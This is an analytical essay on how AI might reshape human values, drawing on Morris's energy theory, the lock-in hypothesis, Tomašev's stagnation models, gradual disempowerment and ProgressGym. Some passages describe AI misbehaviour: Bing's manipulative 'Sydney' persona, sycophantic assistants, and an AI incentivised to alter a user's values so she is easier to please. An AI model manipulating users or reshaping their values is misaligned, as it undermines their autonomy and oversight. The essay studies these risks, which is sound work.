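AI could change people's values without discussing them, by changing how people earn a living or how often they need one another's help. Older technologies seem to have had such effects. But no generation has yet grown up with capable AI, so most predictions rest on what happened after people took up farming, coal or contraception.

### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

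In 1982, an old man in the Greek village of Assiros rode his donkey past a group of archaeology students while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. When a student asked why she wasn't riding, the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. Ian Morris, who was in the group, admits that the man may have been teasing them, but his wife was still carrying the sack. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Morris tries to explain why the answer seemed natural to the villager and shocked the students.

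His explanation is that the way a society gets its energy, including its food, determines which values help it to succeed. He concentrates on attitudes to hierarchy and violence:

| Main source of energy | Attitude to hierarchy | Attitude to violence |
|---|---|---|
| Wild plants and animals | prefer equality | quite tolerant |
| Farming | prefer hierarchy | less tolerant |
| Coal, oil and gas | prefer most kinds of equality | very intolerant |

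Foragers have to keep moving to follow their food, which limits how they can organise themselves. Farmers stay in one place and need roads, ports and irrigation. In *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Morris says that people could have organised this work in many ways, but top-down rule clearly prevailed. Rulers also punished private violence, because they wanted their subjects to plough fields and pay taxes instead of burning down each other's farms.

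Fossil fuels changed which ways of organizing society were advantageous. As more people in 19th-century Britain got rich from industry, some argued that the country would make better use of its new energy if more of them had a say in government. By the end of the century, people who defended slavery or opposed votes for women were beginning to look like crackpots.

Nobody had to plan any of this. As Wiblin and Harris summarise the theory, people whose values held back growth lost wealth and influence to their neighbours, and societies that failed to adapt risked conquest. These are the two processes described earlier, copying the successful and competition between groups, operating over thousands of years. In this account, energy influences a society's values without dictating them, by changing the advantages and disadvantages of each choice.

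The same source of energy can support very different values, at least for a few decades. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany were industrial societies too, and both tried to run everything from the top.

If the theory is right, the values people hold dearest today will stop being useful at some point, and Morris expects that to happen fairly soon. A fourth set of values would then replace them.

### Objections to the theory

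The book includes four responses. The classicist Richard Seaford objects that classical Athens, a democratic farming society, is too important an exception to treat as minor. The historian Jonathan Spence complains that the theory gives no feeling of what it was like to live in any of these societies. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes the values a society holds from those that are really right, and the theory can explain only the first. The novelist Margaret Atwood considers what would happen to values if civilisation collapsed.

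Morris replies to Seaford and Spence that all scholarship simplifies, so the only question is how much simplification a problem needs. Pitetti (2017), in a review also titled *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, calls this reply flippant and thinks Morris's three types of society hide more than they reveal.

Seaford also says that the theory takes for granted that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change, and that this idea suits today's ruling class. Morris dismisses this as a hunt for an imaginary wizard behind the curtain. Seaford's charge identifies the assumption that the rest of the theory depends on, though it doesn't show that the assumption is false. If competition doesn't weed out unhelpful values, there is no reason to expect each age to end up with the values it needs.

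Pitetti adds an objection based on one of the book's stories. As a graduate student, Morris went to Kenya determined not to behave like a colonial anthropologist with a staff of underpaid locals. He soon found he couldn't manage alone and hired local women to cook and carry water. Morris presents this as a man from a fossil-fuel society adjusting to the values of a farming one. Pitetti answers that Kenya and England belong to the same age, because industrial countries depend on resources from poorer ones.

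Forecasting is harder if the whole world now belongs to one fossil-fuel economy, because the last row of the table then describes a single case, and it is hard to separate the effects of coal and oil from those of capitalism, empire or mass schooling. The Kenyan story also shows that behaviour can easily change while values stay the same. A student who hires a cook because he can't light the stove may still value equality as much as he did at home. Historians face the same problem when they study people who left few written records, since a palace is evidence that somebody had power but not that everyone else approved.

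Morris told Wiblin and Harris that the correlations are very strong but that much about their cause is still open to debate.

### How work and markets teach people what to value

Economists usually take people's preferences as given and ask how markets satisfy them. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), the economist Samuel Bowles argued that markets, workplaces and other institutions also shape what people prefer. These institutions reward some kinds of behaviour, and people who practise that behaviour every day can carry the habit home and teach it to their children.

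The sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues found evidence in the United States, Japan and Poland that work shapes people's values. Men whose jobs let them use their own judgement valued self-direction more, for themselves and their children, than men who followed orders all day. But men who already valued self-direction may have looked for such jobs, so the correlation doesn't prove that work shaped their values.

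An experiment in Israel, which Bowles has often discussed, avoids that problem. Several daycare centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, but now saw lateness as something they could buy. Their general concern for other people probably hadn't changed, but they no longer thought of this situation as a moral one, and removing the fine didn't reverse that.

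Kohn's findings suggest that parents might come to value obedience more if AI takes over the parts of their jobs that need judgement and leaves them to carry out its instructions, or independence more if it takes over the routine parts. If software makes it easy to pay a stranger for every small favour, favours between neighbours could become purchases, as lateness did in Haifa. These are guesses based on studies of older workplaces and one kind of fine.

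### Tracing one technology step by step

One classification in the philosophy of technology lists six ways in which a technology can change people's beliefs about right and wrong. The last column here is speculation about AI:

| What changes | Past example | What AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| The options people have | Ventilators kept bodies alive after the brain had died, which raised the question of when doctors may take organs | Let people talk to an imitation of a dead parent |
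| What a choice costs | Contraception made sex outside marriage less risky | Make it quick to check whether a seller is honest |
| Whom people can have relationships with | The internet connected distant strangers | Offer artificial friends and partners |
| What people expect of each other | Email led employers to expect fast replies | Lead patients to expect a doctor's answer at midnight |
| Who has power | Online prices helped car buyers to resist pushy sellers | Make employers less dependent on workers |
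| How people see things | Ultrasound showed parents the foetus as a separate being | Lead people to see one another as faulty machines |

Contraception shows how one change can lead to another:

1. Without contraception, a couple's chance of a pregnancy within a year was upwards of 85%, by some estimates. Cheap, effective contraception cut it to under 5%.
2. Sex outside marriage became less risky, so more unmarried couples had it.
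3. As it became common, fewer people thought it shameful. Even where the dominant religion still condemned it, most people came to ignore that rule.
4. Some of these couples used no contraception, or it failed. The economist Marina Adshade argues that more children were therefore born outside marriage, and that this weakened the stigma against unmarried parents as well.

Simple arithmetic explains the fourth step, which looks paradoxical. Suppose 10 unmarried couples in a town have sex without contraception, leading to about 8.5 pregnancies a year. Later, 70 unmarried couples are having sex, and 60 of them use contraception. Those 60 have about 3 pregnancies a year and the other 10 still have about 8.5, so the total rises to about 11.5.

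The first two steps don't require a change in values, because people may have been doing what they had always wanted to do. Their values changed in the last two steps, once the new behaviour had become ordinary.

Contraception wasn't the only cause of these changes. Laws, women's education and women's wages also changed over the same decades. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) argues that moral concepts also affect how a technology changes morality, and gives "reproductive autonomy" as an example. In a society without that concept, married couples might have used the same pills to space out their children while the rules for unmarried people survived. Steinert, in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, likewise found several mechanisms, rather than one, behind four historical cases of radical moral change.

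These complications make AI's effects hard to predict. Someone who knew in 1950 exactly how well the pill would work could have predicted fewer unwanted pregnancies per couple, but would have had trouble predicting that unmarried mothers would gain respect.

### Would abundance make people more tolerant and generous?

The optimistic prediction is that AI will make people rich and safe, and therefore kinder. If Inglehart was right that people who grow up secure become more tolerant, children born into that security should be more tolerant than their parents.

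Past growth supports this only in part. Countries that became richer did tend to become more tolerant, but the size of the change varied widely, even between Canada and Hong Kong, where incomes both doubled. People can also become more tolerant without becoming more generous, and the evidence that growth increases generosity is weaker. Cooperation in American experiments rose slightly during sixty years of growth, but almost everything else changed too, so growth may not be the cause.

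People can also become richer without becoming more secure. Suppose a woman loses her job to AI and lives on a government payment that is twice her old wage but depends on a vote in parliament every year. She may feel less safe than before, because she no longer has anything to bargain with.

Labour-saving machines don't always reduce the amount of work people do. The economist Jeremy Greenwood argues that washing machines and ready-made meals freed women to take paid jobs, and that people then came to expect women to do paid work. Others reply that families started to expect cleaner clothes, so women did more washing. If AI raises expectations in the same way, people might spend the extra wealth it creates on keeping up with one another and feel no more secure than they do now.

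The theory of energy and values could also support the opposite prediction. According to the theory, giving more people a say benefited Britain because many people were taking part in industry. If AI did most of the work, a country might lose little by ignoring its citizens, and competition might favour hierarchy again, as it did among farmers.

Pitetti recommends a different book on energy, Timothy Mitchell's *Carbon Democracy* (2011), for its attention to who holds power. Mitchell examines how mines, wells and pipelines affected struggles between owners and workers. Coal miners could halt a country by striking, which helped them win political rights. Oil needed fewer workers and flowed through pipes that were harder to block. An economy that ran on AI might need fewer workers still. Some researchers fear that people could slowly lose influence in this way, which they call gradual disempowerment.

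So whether AI makes people more tolerant may depend less on how much wealth it creates than on whether ordinary people can count on a share of it.

### What industrial robots did to voting

The best evidence on job loss comes from factories. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

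The researchers estimated which occupations each person would probably have entered in the labour market as it was before the robots came. They didn't rely on people's current jobs because automation may already have moved some of them. A welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a van would look like someone robots had never threatened. The researchers then combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots.

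People with greater exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties. This held even after the researchers accounted for other explanations, such as hostility to immigrants and worries about status.

But a change in how people vote doesn't necessarily mean their values have changed. Some of these voters may have cared about the same things as before, such as a steady job, but given up on the parties that had promised to protect it. Others may have come to care more about order and national identity. The study also doesn't show whether they became less willing to help a neighbour or share money with a stranger.

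The result also may not apply to AI. Industrial robots mostly replaced manual workers in factories, many of them in towns that depended on one industry. AI can do office work, so it threatens the jobs of people with more education, who often live in large cities and have different politics. They might also turn to the radical right, or demand higher taxes on AI companies. The robot study gives us reason to expect job loss to have political effects, but we can't reliably predict from it what those effects will be.

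### What if people need one another less?

According to the pessimistic prediction, people learned to cooperate because they needed one another, and they may stop if AI meets those needs instead, even if no one becomes poor.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello traces the beginnings of morality to hunting in teams. In his account, people with spears could kill large animals, but it was much easier when some hunters drove the animal into the open and others threw. Each hunter came to expect certain things of the others and to blame those who let the team down, and he thinks duties grew out of these expectations. On this account, spears helped to make people moral by making them depend on one another. A technology that let each hunter feed himself alone might undo some of that.

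A simple model shows how. Two neighbours decide every month whether to help each other. Each scores 8 if both help and 4 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper scores 0 and the other scores 12. If either fails to help, they never help each other again. Each month there is a 60% chance that they will still be neighbours the next month, so they are neighbours for 2.5 months on average.

A neighbour who always helps can expect 8 a month for 2.5 months, or 20. One who cheats in the first month can expect 12 that month and 4 a month for the remaining 1.5 months, or 18, so a neighbour does better by always helping.

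Now suppose each has an AI system that can fix a boiler, watch a child and keep its owner company. Each now scores 6 a month without the other's help. Cheating brings 12 + 6 × 1.5, or 21, which is more than helping brings. Yet both would be better off if they kept helping each other, because each would score 8 a month instead of 6.

| | Always help | Cheat in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 18 |
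| AI makes each better off alone | 20 | 21 |
| AI also makes cheating less tempting | 20 | 18 |

The last row adds the optimistic prediction that people with plenty have less to gain from taking advantage of a neighbour. If the score for cheating falls from 12 to 9, cheating brings 9 + 6 × 1.5, or 18, and helping once again brings more than cheating. The two predictions can therefore both be right about how AI affects people. They differ on which effect will be larger, and no one has measured either effect.

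Independence also has advantages that the model leaves out. A wife who can support herself can leave a husband who bullies her. Some people in close-knit villages help their neighbours because they fear what will happen if they don't. If AI freed people from such pressure, they might help each other less often but more willingly.

People in small-scale societies that bought more of their food in markets shared more equally with strangers, even though markets made them less dependent on their neighbours. This gives some reason to hope that people would still cooperate if AI made them less dependent on each other. But markets made people depend on strangers instead, and AI may have a different effect because people don't need to earn a machine's goodwill.

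### Company as well as work

People also need one another for company. Optimists think a relationship with a machine could have real value. Pessimists reply that because the machine needs nothing in return, its owner gets used to affection without mutual respect.

So far, the direct evidence covers only weeks. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a flattering chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives, but the researchers didn't test whether they had become less willing to make sacrifices for others. The claim that AI will weaken cooperation by making people need each other less is still an inference from theory and from evidence about older technologies.

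Even a small change could become hard to reverse. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) gives the example of cars, which made it practical to live in distant suburbs, where people then needed a car. Socializing could follow the same pattern. If a third of a pub's customers started spending their evenings with chatbots, the pub might close, leaving the rest with fewer places to meet. Some of them might then turn to chatbots too, even though they had preferred the pub.

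The large households in China's old rice-growing regions suggest that habits can also outlast the needs that created them. If cooperation fades as slowly once people no longer need it, surveys from the first decades of AI could find little change even if the pessimists are right.

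## Will AI narrow or freeze the values of whole societies?

In 2023, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues argued that machines now take part in all three parts of cultural evolution: variation, transmission and selection. If they are right, AI could affect a society's values even if a single conversation rarely changes anyone's. It might narrow them, so that people who used to disagree come to care about the same things. It might instead freeze them, so that they no longer change when conditions do, or do both.

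*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of all three parts. Image generators add variation by producing, for example, hundreds of designs for an avocado-shaped chair in seconds. Chatbots pass on knowledge to many people. Recommendation systems influence which posts and videos people see, and therefore which ideas spread. People also select among the behaviors of AI models. When a company trains its model on users' choices between answers, the behavior they prefer carries over into the next version.

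Earlier technologies did only some of this. A printing press could make a thousand copies of a sermon, but a person had to write it.

### How people and models learn from each other

Language models learn from text that people write and from people's ratings of the models' answers. People then learn from the models and write more text, which companies use to train later models. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes AI as both reflecting culture and driving it. It argues that as models get better at measuring a culture, they get worse at predicting how it will change, because they are now changing it.

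Learning from one another is usually good, but it misleads people when they mistake their own opinions, repeated back to them, for independent evidence. Suppose Marta suspects that the schools in her country are getting worse, and says so to a chatbot. The next version of the chatbot, trained on her remark and thousands like it, tells her that the schools are getting worse. She becomes more confident, although the chatbot's answer was based partly on her own suspicion.

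### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly change. It also suggests that on questions of value, where there is no objective truth to find, a population could settle on harmful views such as racism.

In their mathematical model, a group of users and one chatbot try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every user takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and tells the chatbot what they now believe. The chatbot combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Both sides discount what they hear by a level of trust, where 0.2 means that other people's evidence counts a fifth as much as one's own. Users don't realise that the chatbot's answer already includes their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice.

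Suppose there are 100 users, with a trust of 0.2 in each direction. One user's measurement counts as 0.2 of a measurement to the chatbot. When the chatbot reports back, it counts as 0.04 to each of the 100 users, or 4 measurements in total. The same thing happens on every later trip:

| Trust in each direction | Total weight of one measurement after one trip | After five trips | What the group ends up believing |
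|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.001 | the right number |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | the right number, but with too much confidence |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1,024 | a wrong number |

In the last row, early errors grow faster than new measurements can correct them. This happens whenever the number of users, multiplied by the chatbot's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the chatbot, is greater than 1.

In this model, a group with millions of users seems almost certain to end up wrong, because the chatbot treats each additional user as additional evidence. If it instead averaged the views of 100 users, its trust in each would be 0.01, and the group would end up wrong only if users trusted the chatbot more than their own measurements. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group gets larger. Other forces can also break the loop, such as fact-checking and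 the ability of some AI systems to learn from sources other than people.

The researchers then simulated the loop with words instead of numbers. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people who held opinions on questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority they consulted. They thought it was an expert, but it only summarised what they had told it. On one question, about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps and had nearly all converged after 200 rounds.

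This shows the loop can produce agreement where there was none. It is weaker evidence that real people would behave the same way, because the researchers used one model for every role and told each simulated person how much to trust the authority.

Qiu and colleagues also studied WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. After the release of some new versions, the range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly and stayed lower. They call this the first real-world evidence of a feedback loop that reinforces users' beliefs. In other cases the range grew over time, perhaps because people found more uses for the models.

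I doubt that the sudden falls are much evidence of a change in values. A new version can attract different users or encourage people to use it for different tasks, and either could change the mix of messages overnight. Values seldom change that fast, so if the loop were changing what people care about, I would expect a gradual decline over many months.

### Are writing and opinions becoming more uniform?

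There is better evidence that models' answers vary less than people's opinions. Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the responses of several language models. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites this study and two earlier ones that suggest whose views the models reflect. One found that training on human ratings had moved models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people. The other found that models' default answers were closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries.

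This would narrow people's opinions only if they adopted the models' answers. The experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that people sometimes do, at least for a short time. Qiu and colleagues cite other experiments, including one with an AI-powered search system, in which groups' opinions became less diverse after they used AI. They also note that much of this evidence comes from laboratories, where people may behave differently than they do at home.

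Uniform writing is also weaker evidence of narrowing values than uniform opinion is. Two people who disagree about abortion can ask the same chatbot to polish their letters to a newspaper. The letters may come back with similar paragraphs and the same polite closing sentence, but one still calls for a ban and the other still opposes it. A researcher who measured only vocabulary and style would see convergence and miss that the writers disagreed as much as before.

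Surveys alone won't settle the question, because opinions can converge for reasons unrelated to AI. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on how the meanings of words change, treats machine-written text as one input among several and stresses the need to separate its effects from ordinary change. Researchers could do this for values by comparing similar towns or schools that started using AI at different times.

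### A model that stays the same and a model that learns

A simple example shows when AI would freeze values and when it would only slow their change. Suppose we measure how much people value independence on a scale from 0 to 100. People start at 50, but new conditions, such as a change in the kinds of work available, now favour 80. In each period, people move a tenth of the way towards 80 and a tenth of the way towards an AI model's position on the scale, which also starts at 50.

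If the model never changes, people settle at 65. At that point, conditions pull them up by 1.5 points a period (a tenth of 15) and the model pulls them down by the same amount. Now suppose the company keeps retraining the model, so that it moves a tenth of the way towards people's current views in each period:

| Periods | No AI | Model fixed at 50 | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
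| 10 | 70 | 63 | 65 |
| 20 | 76 | 65 | 70 |
| 50 | 80 | 65 | 77 |
| 100 | 80 | 65 | 80 |

With the retrained model, people do reach 80, but much later. They pass 75 after about 38 periods, compared with 17 without AI.

The delay never ends if conditions keep changing. Suppose the value that conditions favour rises by one point every period. Without AI, people would always be 10 points behind, and with the retrained model they would be 20 points behind. Tomašev and colleagues derive a general formula:

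lag = *v* × (1 + *a*/*m*) / *w*

Here *v* is how far conditions move in each period, *w* is the share of the gap between themselves and those conditions that people close, *a* is the share of their gap with the model that people close, and *m* is the share of that gap that the model closes. If the model were four times as influential (*a* = 0.4), people would be 50 points behind conditions. If instead the company retrained the model five times as fast (*m* = 0.5), they would be 12 points behind.

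Retraining doesn't prevent narrowing, however. Suppose conditions favour 80 in the north of a country and 20 in the south, and both regions start at 50:

| AI model | North settles at | South settles at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| One model, fixed at 50 | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| One model, retrained on the national average | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| A separate model for each region, retrained on its views | 80 | 20 | 60 |

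The national average stays at 50, so a shared model keeps pulling both regions towards the middle however often the company retrains it. Separate models preserve the difference between the regions, but each still slows change in its own region. Separate models could also converge if companies trained them on one another's output. In a simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, the assistants of two people who had never met grew more alike in this way.

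Institutions could make the delay worse, because laws and workplaces respond to what people value. Suppose outside pressures alone would move conditions 6 points a period, but institutions pull conditions back towards people's current views as strongly as conditions pull those views forward. By the researchers' formula, conditions would then move 3 points a period without AI and only 2 with the retrained model. The researchers call this "double stagnation".

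People might not notice any of this. The main simulation gives each of 1,000 people a personal assistant, and they keep using it as long as it agrees with them, even when both they and the assistant are badly out of date. A sycophantic assistant makes it harder for people to see how out of date they are.

Some of these results follow from the assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues measure people's welfare by how closely their values fit current conditions, so anything that slows adaptation looks harmful. They concede that conditions sometimes change for the worse, as when a government stops protecting human rights, and that an AI that kept older values might then protect people.

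The simulation also leaves out births and deaths. That is a serious omission if most change in values comes from new generations, as Kiley and Vaisey concluded from American surveys. An AI that had no effect on anyone over 30 could still slow change in a society's values by teaching children their grandparents' values.

### What if culture no longer needs people?

So far, AI has been one influence among many on people who still make their own culture. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what would happen if AI replaced people in most of their roles. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because they can't function without us. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and firms sell mostly to people. If employers and governments no longer depended on people, people could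 gradually lose influence over them.

A custom that ruins the people who follow it tends to disappear with them. A sect that forbids its members to have children, for example, must keep finding converts or die out. This protects people somewhat from the worst ideas. If AI systems wrote most stories, chose which ones to promote and kept people company, a custom could keep spreading even if it did its human followers no good.

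None of this requires a hostile AI. A newspaper that insists on human writers might lose readers to a cheaper rival, which would put financial pressure on even an editor who dislikes AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressures to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which would make further replacement easier.

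*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) develops the cultural part of this argument. The title is Sahoo's term for a process in which AI gradually takes over how communities make, choose, pass on and argue about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't tell that this has happened. AI can displace people as producers, as the editors who decide what others see, and as partners in conversation. Sahoo considers the last the most profound, because people work out what they believe by talking to one another.

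Sahoo thinks cultural disempowerment is harder to notice than the economic or political kind. People can tell when they lose their jobs or when their votes stop counting. But if AI changes what people want, they may be content with the result. Someone who comes to prefer a chatbot to his friends, for example, won't complain about seeing them less.

This is possible but hard to test, because if people's contentment can be a symptom of capture, critics can always say that a happy society is a captured one. In Sahoo's main example, a pattern of behaviour seems to have spread between AI models, but people noticed it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted a moody, manipulative personality called "Sydney" in some long conversations. People found Sydney disturbing and said so within weeks. Articles about it could become training data for later models, and researchers could readily prompt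 models from other companies to behave in a similar way.

He also says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and eroded trust. But according to Qiu and colleagues, studies have produced conflicting results on whether recommendation systems create echo chambers, and systematic reviews are inconclusive.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out another weakness in stories of gradual disempowerment, which is that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people slowly lose influence. AI progress depends on chip factories and power grids, which in turn depend on working institutions. If those institutions stopped serving people, strikes, unrest or incompetence could interrupt that progress. AI that could run the factories and grids by itself would remove this obstacle, so the objection is strongest in the early stages.

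### Could AI speed up change or add variety?

Machines may invent things that people would not have thought of. In one game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a 37th move that looked bizarre to human experts. Han and colleagues use it as an example of a strategy that was both better than what people had found and alien to human culture.

Such inventions can last. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports an experiment in which people learned strategies that a machine had discovered and passed them on to others. People understood and preserved a strategy only when it was not too hard to learn and teach, and they could see that it worked better than the alternatives.

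Values meet that last condition less easily than strategies do. A Go player who copies a new move finds out within hours whether it helps her win, but a family that adopts a new view of what children owe their parents may not know for decades whether it was wise, and may never agree on how to judge it. I therefore expect machines to add lasting variety to science, games and design sooner than to morality.

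AI could still indirectly make values more varied. It can translate, so a teenager in a strict village can read arguments that nobody around him would make. It can also loosen beliefs that had seemed fixed. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Some of the people most worried about AI's effect on culture expect it to speed up change, which is close to the opposite of freezing values. In Sahoo's summary, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could produce and test new ideas much faster than people can, leaving societies too little time to develop defences against harmful ones.

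Both predictions could come true, because they may apply to different parts of a culture. Slang, jokes and political slogans could change every week while most people's views of family or freedom stayed close to the answers they all got from the same AI models. Speed can also reduce variety. If a new idea took fifty years to cross a continent, villages at the far end had fifty years to develop ideas of their own, and they would lose that time if AI spread the idea in a day.

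Opinion would be more likely to narrow if everyone consulted a single model than if people used dozens of models with different views. But competition between companies produces variety only if their models differ, and the models in the five-country study all varied less than people did.

### Can AI keep up with changing values?

If the danger comes from models falling behind as human values change, an obvious remedy is to make them keep up. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built tests for this using historical texts from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, they trained language models on that century's texts to stand in for the people of the time. They measured each model's values with 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, priorities and worldviews.

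An AI system that takes the tests moves forward through history one century at a time. It has three tasks:

- **Follow:** learn the values of each century as they change, and match them.
- **Predict:** use the changes so far to get close to the values of later centuries.
- **Co-evolve:** do this while its own answers affect the simulated people, because the researchers train those people on what the system tells them. The score depends on whether the people end up closer to the values of later centuries.

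If people have moved from 50 to 53 and then to 56 on the scale used earlier, a system that follows them aims for 56, while one that projects the trend aims for 59. Qiu and colleagues think following is not enough, because a model that reflects today's values still tends to reinforce them.

The co-evolve task is the most realistic because people and AI influence each other. But it treats the values of later centuries as progress, and later values aren't always better. A system that correctly predicted where German politics was heading in the 1920s might have helped spread Nazism early. Averaging over centuries hides such reversals, but a company that retrains its model every few months would have to deal with them.

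The simulated people are also rough substitutes for real ones. Nearly all the texts are in English, and few people in the 13th century could write. The researchers started with Meta's Llama 3 models, which had already learned from modern text, so the simulated medieval people may hold some modern opinions.

Tomašev and colleagues propose an AI assistant that adjusts its own influence. When a person's values have fallen far behind current conditions, the assistant would pull them less strongly towards what it knows of their past and update its picture of them faster. In their simulation, this helps people recover after a sudden change. If the assistant weakens its pull but keeps its old picture of them, it starts to drag them back once they have adapted.

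The proposed assistant needs information about which values current conditions favour to measure how far behind someone is. The researchers supply this information in the simulation. In real life, even with better engineering, somebody would have to choose a substitute, such as income, health or agreement with the majority, and that choice would determine the direction in which the assistant let people change.

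Many companies also give their models a written set of principles, or charter. In the earlier example, suppose the model's views are an equal mix of its users' current views and a charter fixed at 50. People would then settle at 70 instead of 80, however often the company retrained the model on their views. This limit on change may be acceptable for some principles, since few people would want a model to become crueller because its users had. A company can also revise its charter, in which case the charter slows change without stopping it.

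Sahoo proposes giving such decisions to citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, with binding power over AI products that affect culture. New kinds of product would need approval before release. Regulators would also track an index of how much control people still have over culture, and would act if the index fell too fast.

One part of the index compares the diversity of AI-made culture with the diversity of human culture. If AI output scored 2 on a measure of diversity and human culture scored 4, this part would be 0.5. But if human culture also narrowed to 2, it would rise to a perfect 1. Sahoo recognises this problem and suggests that the assemblies recalibrate the standard. He also admits that asking what a community values can entrench views that its own members dispute, so this remedy could itself contribute to lock-in.

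### Whose values count if AI changes them?

If an AI's actions change a person's values, even complete knowledge of those values doesn't settle how the AI should serve that person. The same event can be good by the values the person had before the AI acted and bad by the values they have afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight natural definitions of serving such a person. Each one risked either allowing undesirable influence or making the AI too cautious to be practical.

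An invented example shows why. Nadia is writing a novel, and an AI could turn her into someone who would rather watch videos all day. Omar keeps to himself, and the AI could turn him into someone who loves volunteering. They would rate these lives as follows:

| | Present life | New life, judged by present values | New life, judged by new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Omar | 6 | 4 | 9 |

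The AI could follow several rules:

- **Serve people's present values.** It leaves both of them alone. If everyone's AI did this, few people would change in ways they didn't already want.
- **Make people as satisfied as possible by whatever values they end up with.** It changes both of them, since 9 is more than 8 or 6. Nadia loses her novel and is pleased about it.
- **Average the two judgements of the new life.** It leaves Nadia alone, because her average is 5.5, and changes Omar, because his is 6.5.
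- **Act only if both sets of values favour the change.** It leaves both of them alone.

Averaging seems to give the best results here, and it resembles a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who thinks people should weigh the values of their past, present and future selves. But it rewards an AI for making people easy to please. If the AI could make Nadia enjoy her videos so much that she rated them 15, her average would rise to 8.5, and an AI following the rule would go ahead.

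An AI that required both sets of values to agree would not have this incentive. It would protect Nadia's novel but would also have to leave Omar at home.

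## Would long-run competition destroy cooperative values or produce them?

An AI that served its user's values perfectly could lose to one that served something else. Over centuries, the values that survive may be those that help their holders win. Some writers expect this competition to wear away kindness, leisure and beauty, while others expect it to produce something like friendship. At least one fears that people now face too little competition.

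The spread of farming shows how competition could leave people worse off. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, most hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming themselves. Most people would probably not have chosen this outcome, but nobody was in a position to decide it.

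Assadi calls a future like this an "evolutionary future", meaning one in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. It doesn't have to be bad. Not every competitive society counts, since people may set up markets or elections on purpose, and the term depends on whether anyone chose the overall direction.

Competition could lead to such a future in two ways. If technology eventually stops improving, whatever works best at that point could stay dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what the competitors want, so that even if they later agreed to stop competing and choose their future freely, their choice would reflect those changed values.

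### The case that competition erodes values

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" is a classic statement of the pessimistic view. Moloch, a god to whom people supposedly sacrificed their children, stands for the pressure on competitors to give up things they love to keep up with one another. The AI researcher Beren Millidge summarises the argument as it applies to AI in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025. AI systems can copy themselves quickly, so they may multiply until they are all struggling for resources. Any value that doesn't help a system multiply then puts it at a disadvantage, and systems without that value replace it.

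For example, suppose two AI systems start with equal resources. One reinvests everything it earns and doubles its resources every month. The other loves music and spends a tenth of its earnings on it, so its resources grow by 90% a month.

| Time | Music-lover's share of their combined resources |
|---|---|
| Start | 50% |
| 1 year | 35% |
| 5 years | 4% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

The music-lover gets richer throughout, and nobody attacks it. But after ten years it has almost no influence over what happens next.

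Many societies today still do things that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He offers two reasons why societies may not always be able to do this. First, people today are far richer than they need to be to survive, but if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and a growing population could push it back down. Second, technology changes so fast that a practice can become obsolete before it has spread everywhere. If technology stabilized, the most competitive practices would have time to take over.

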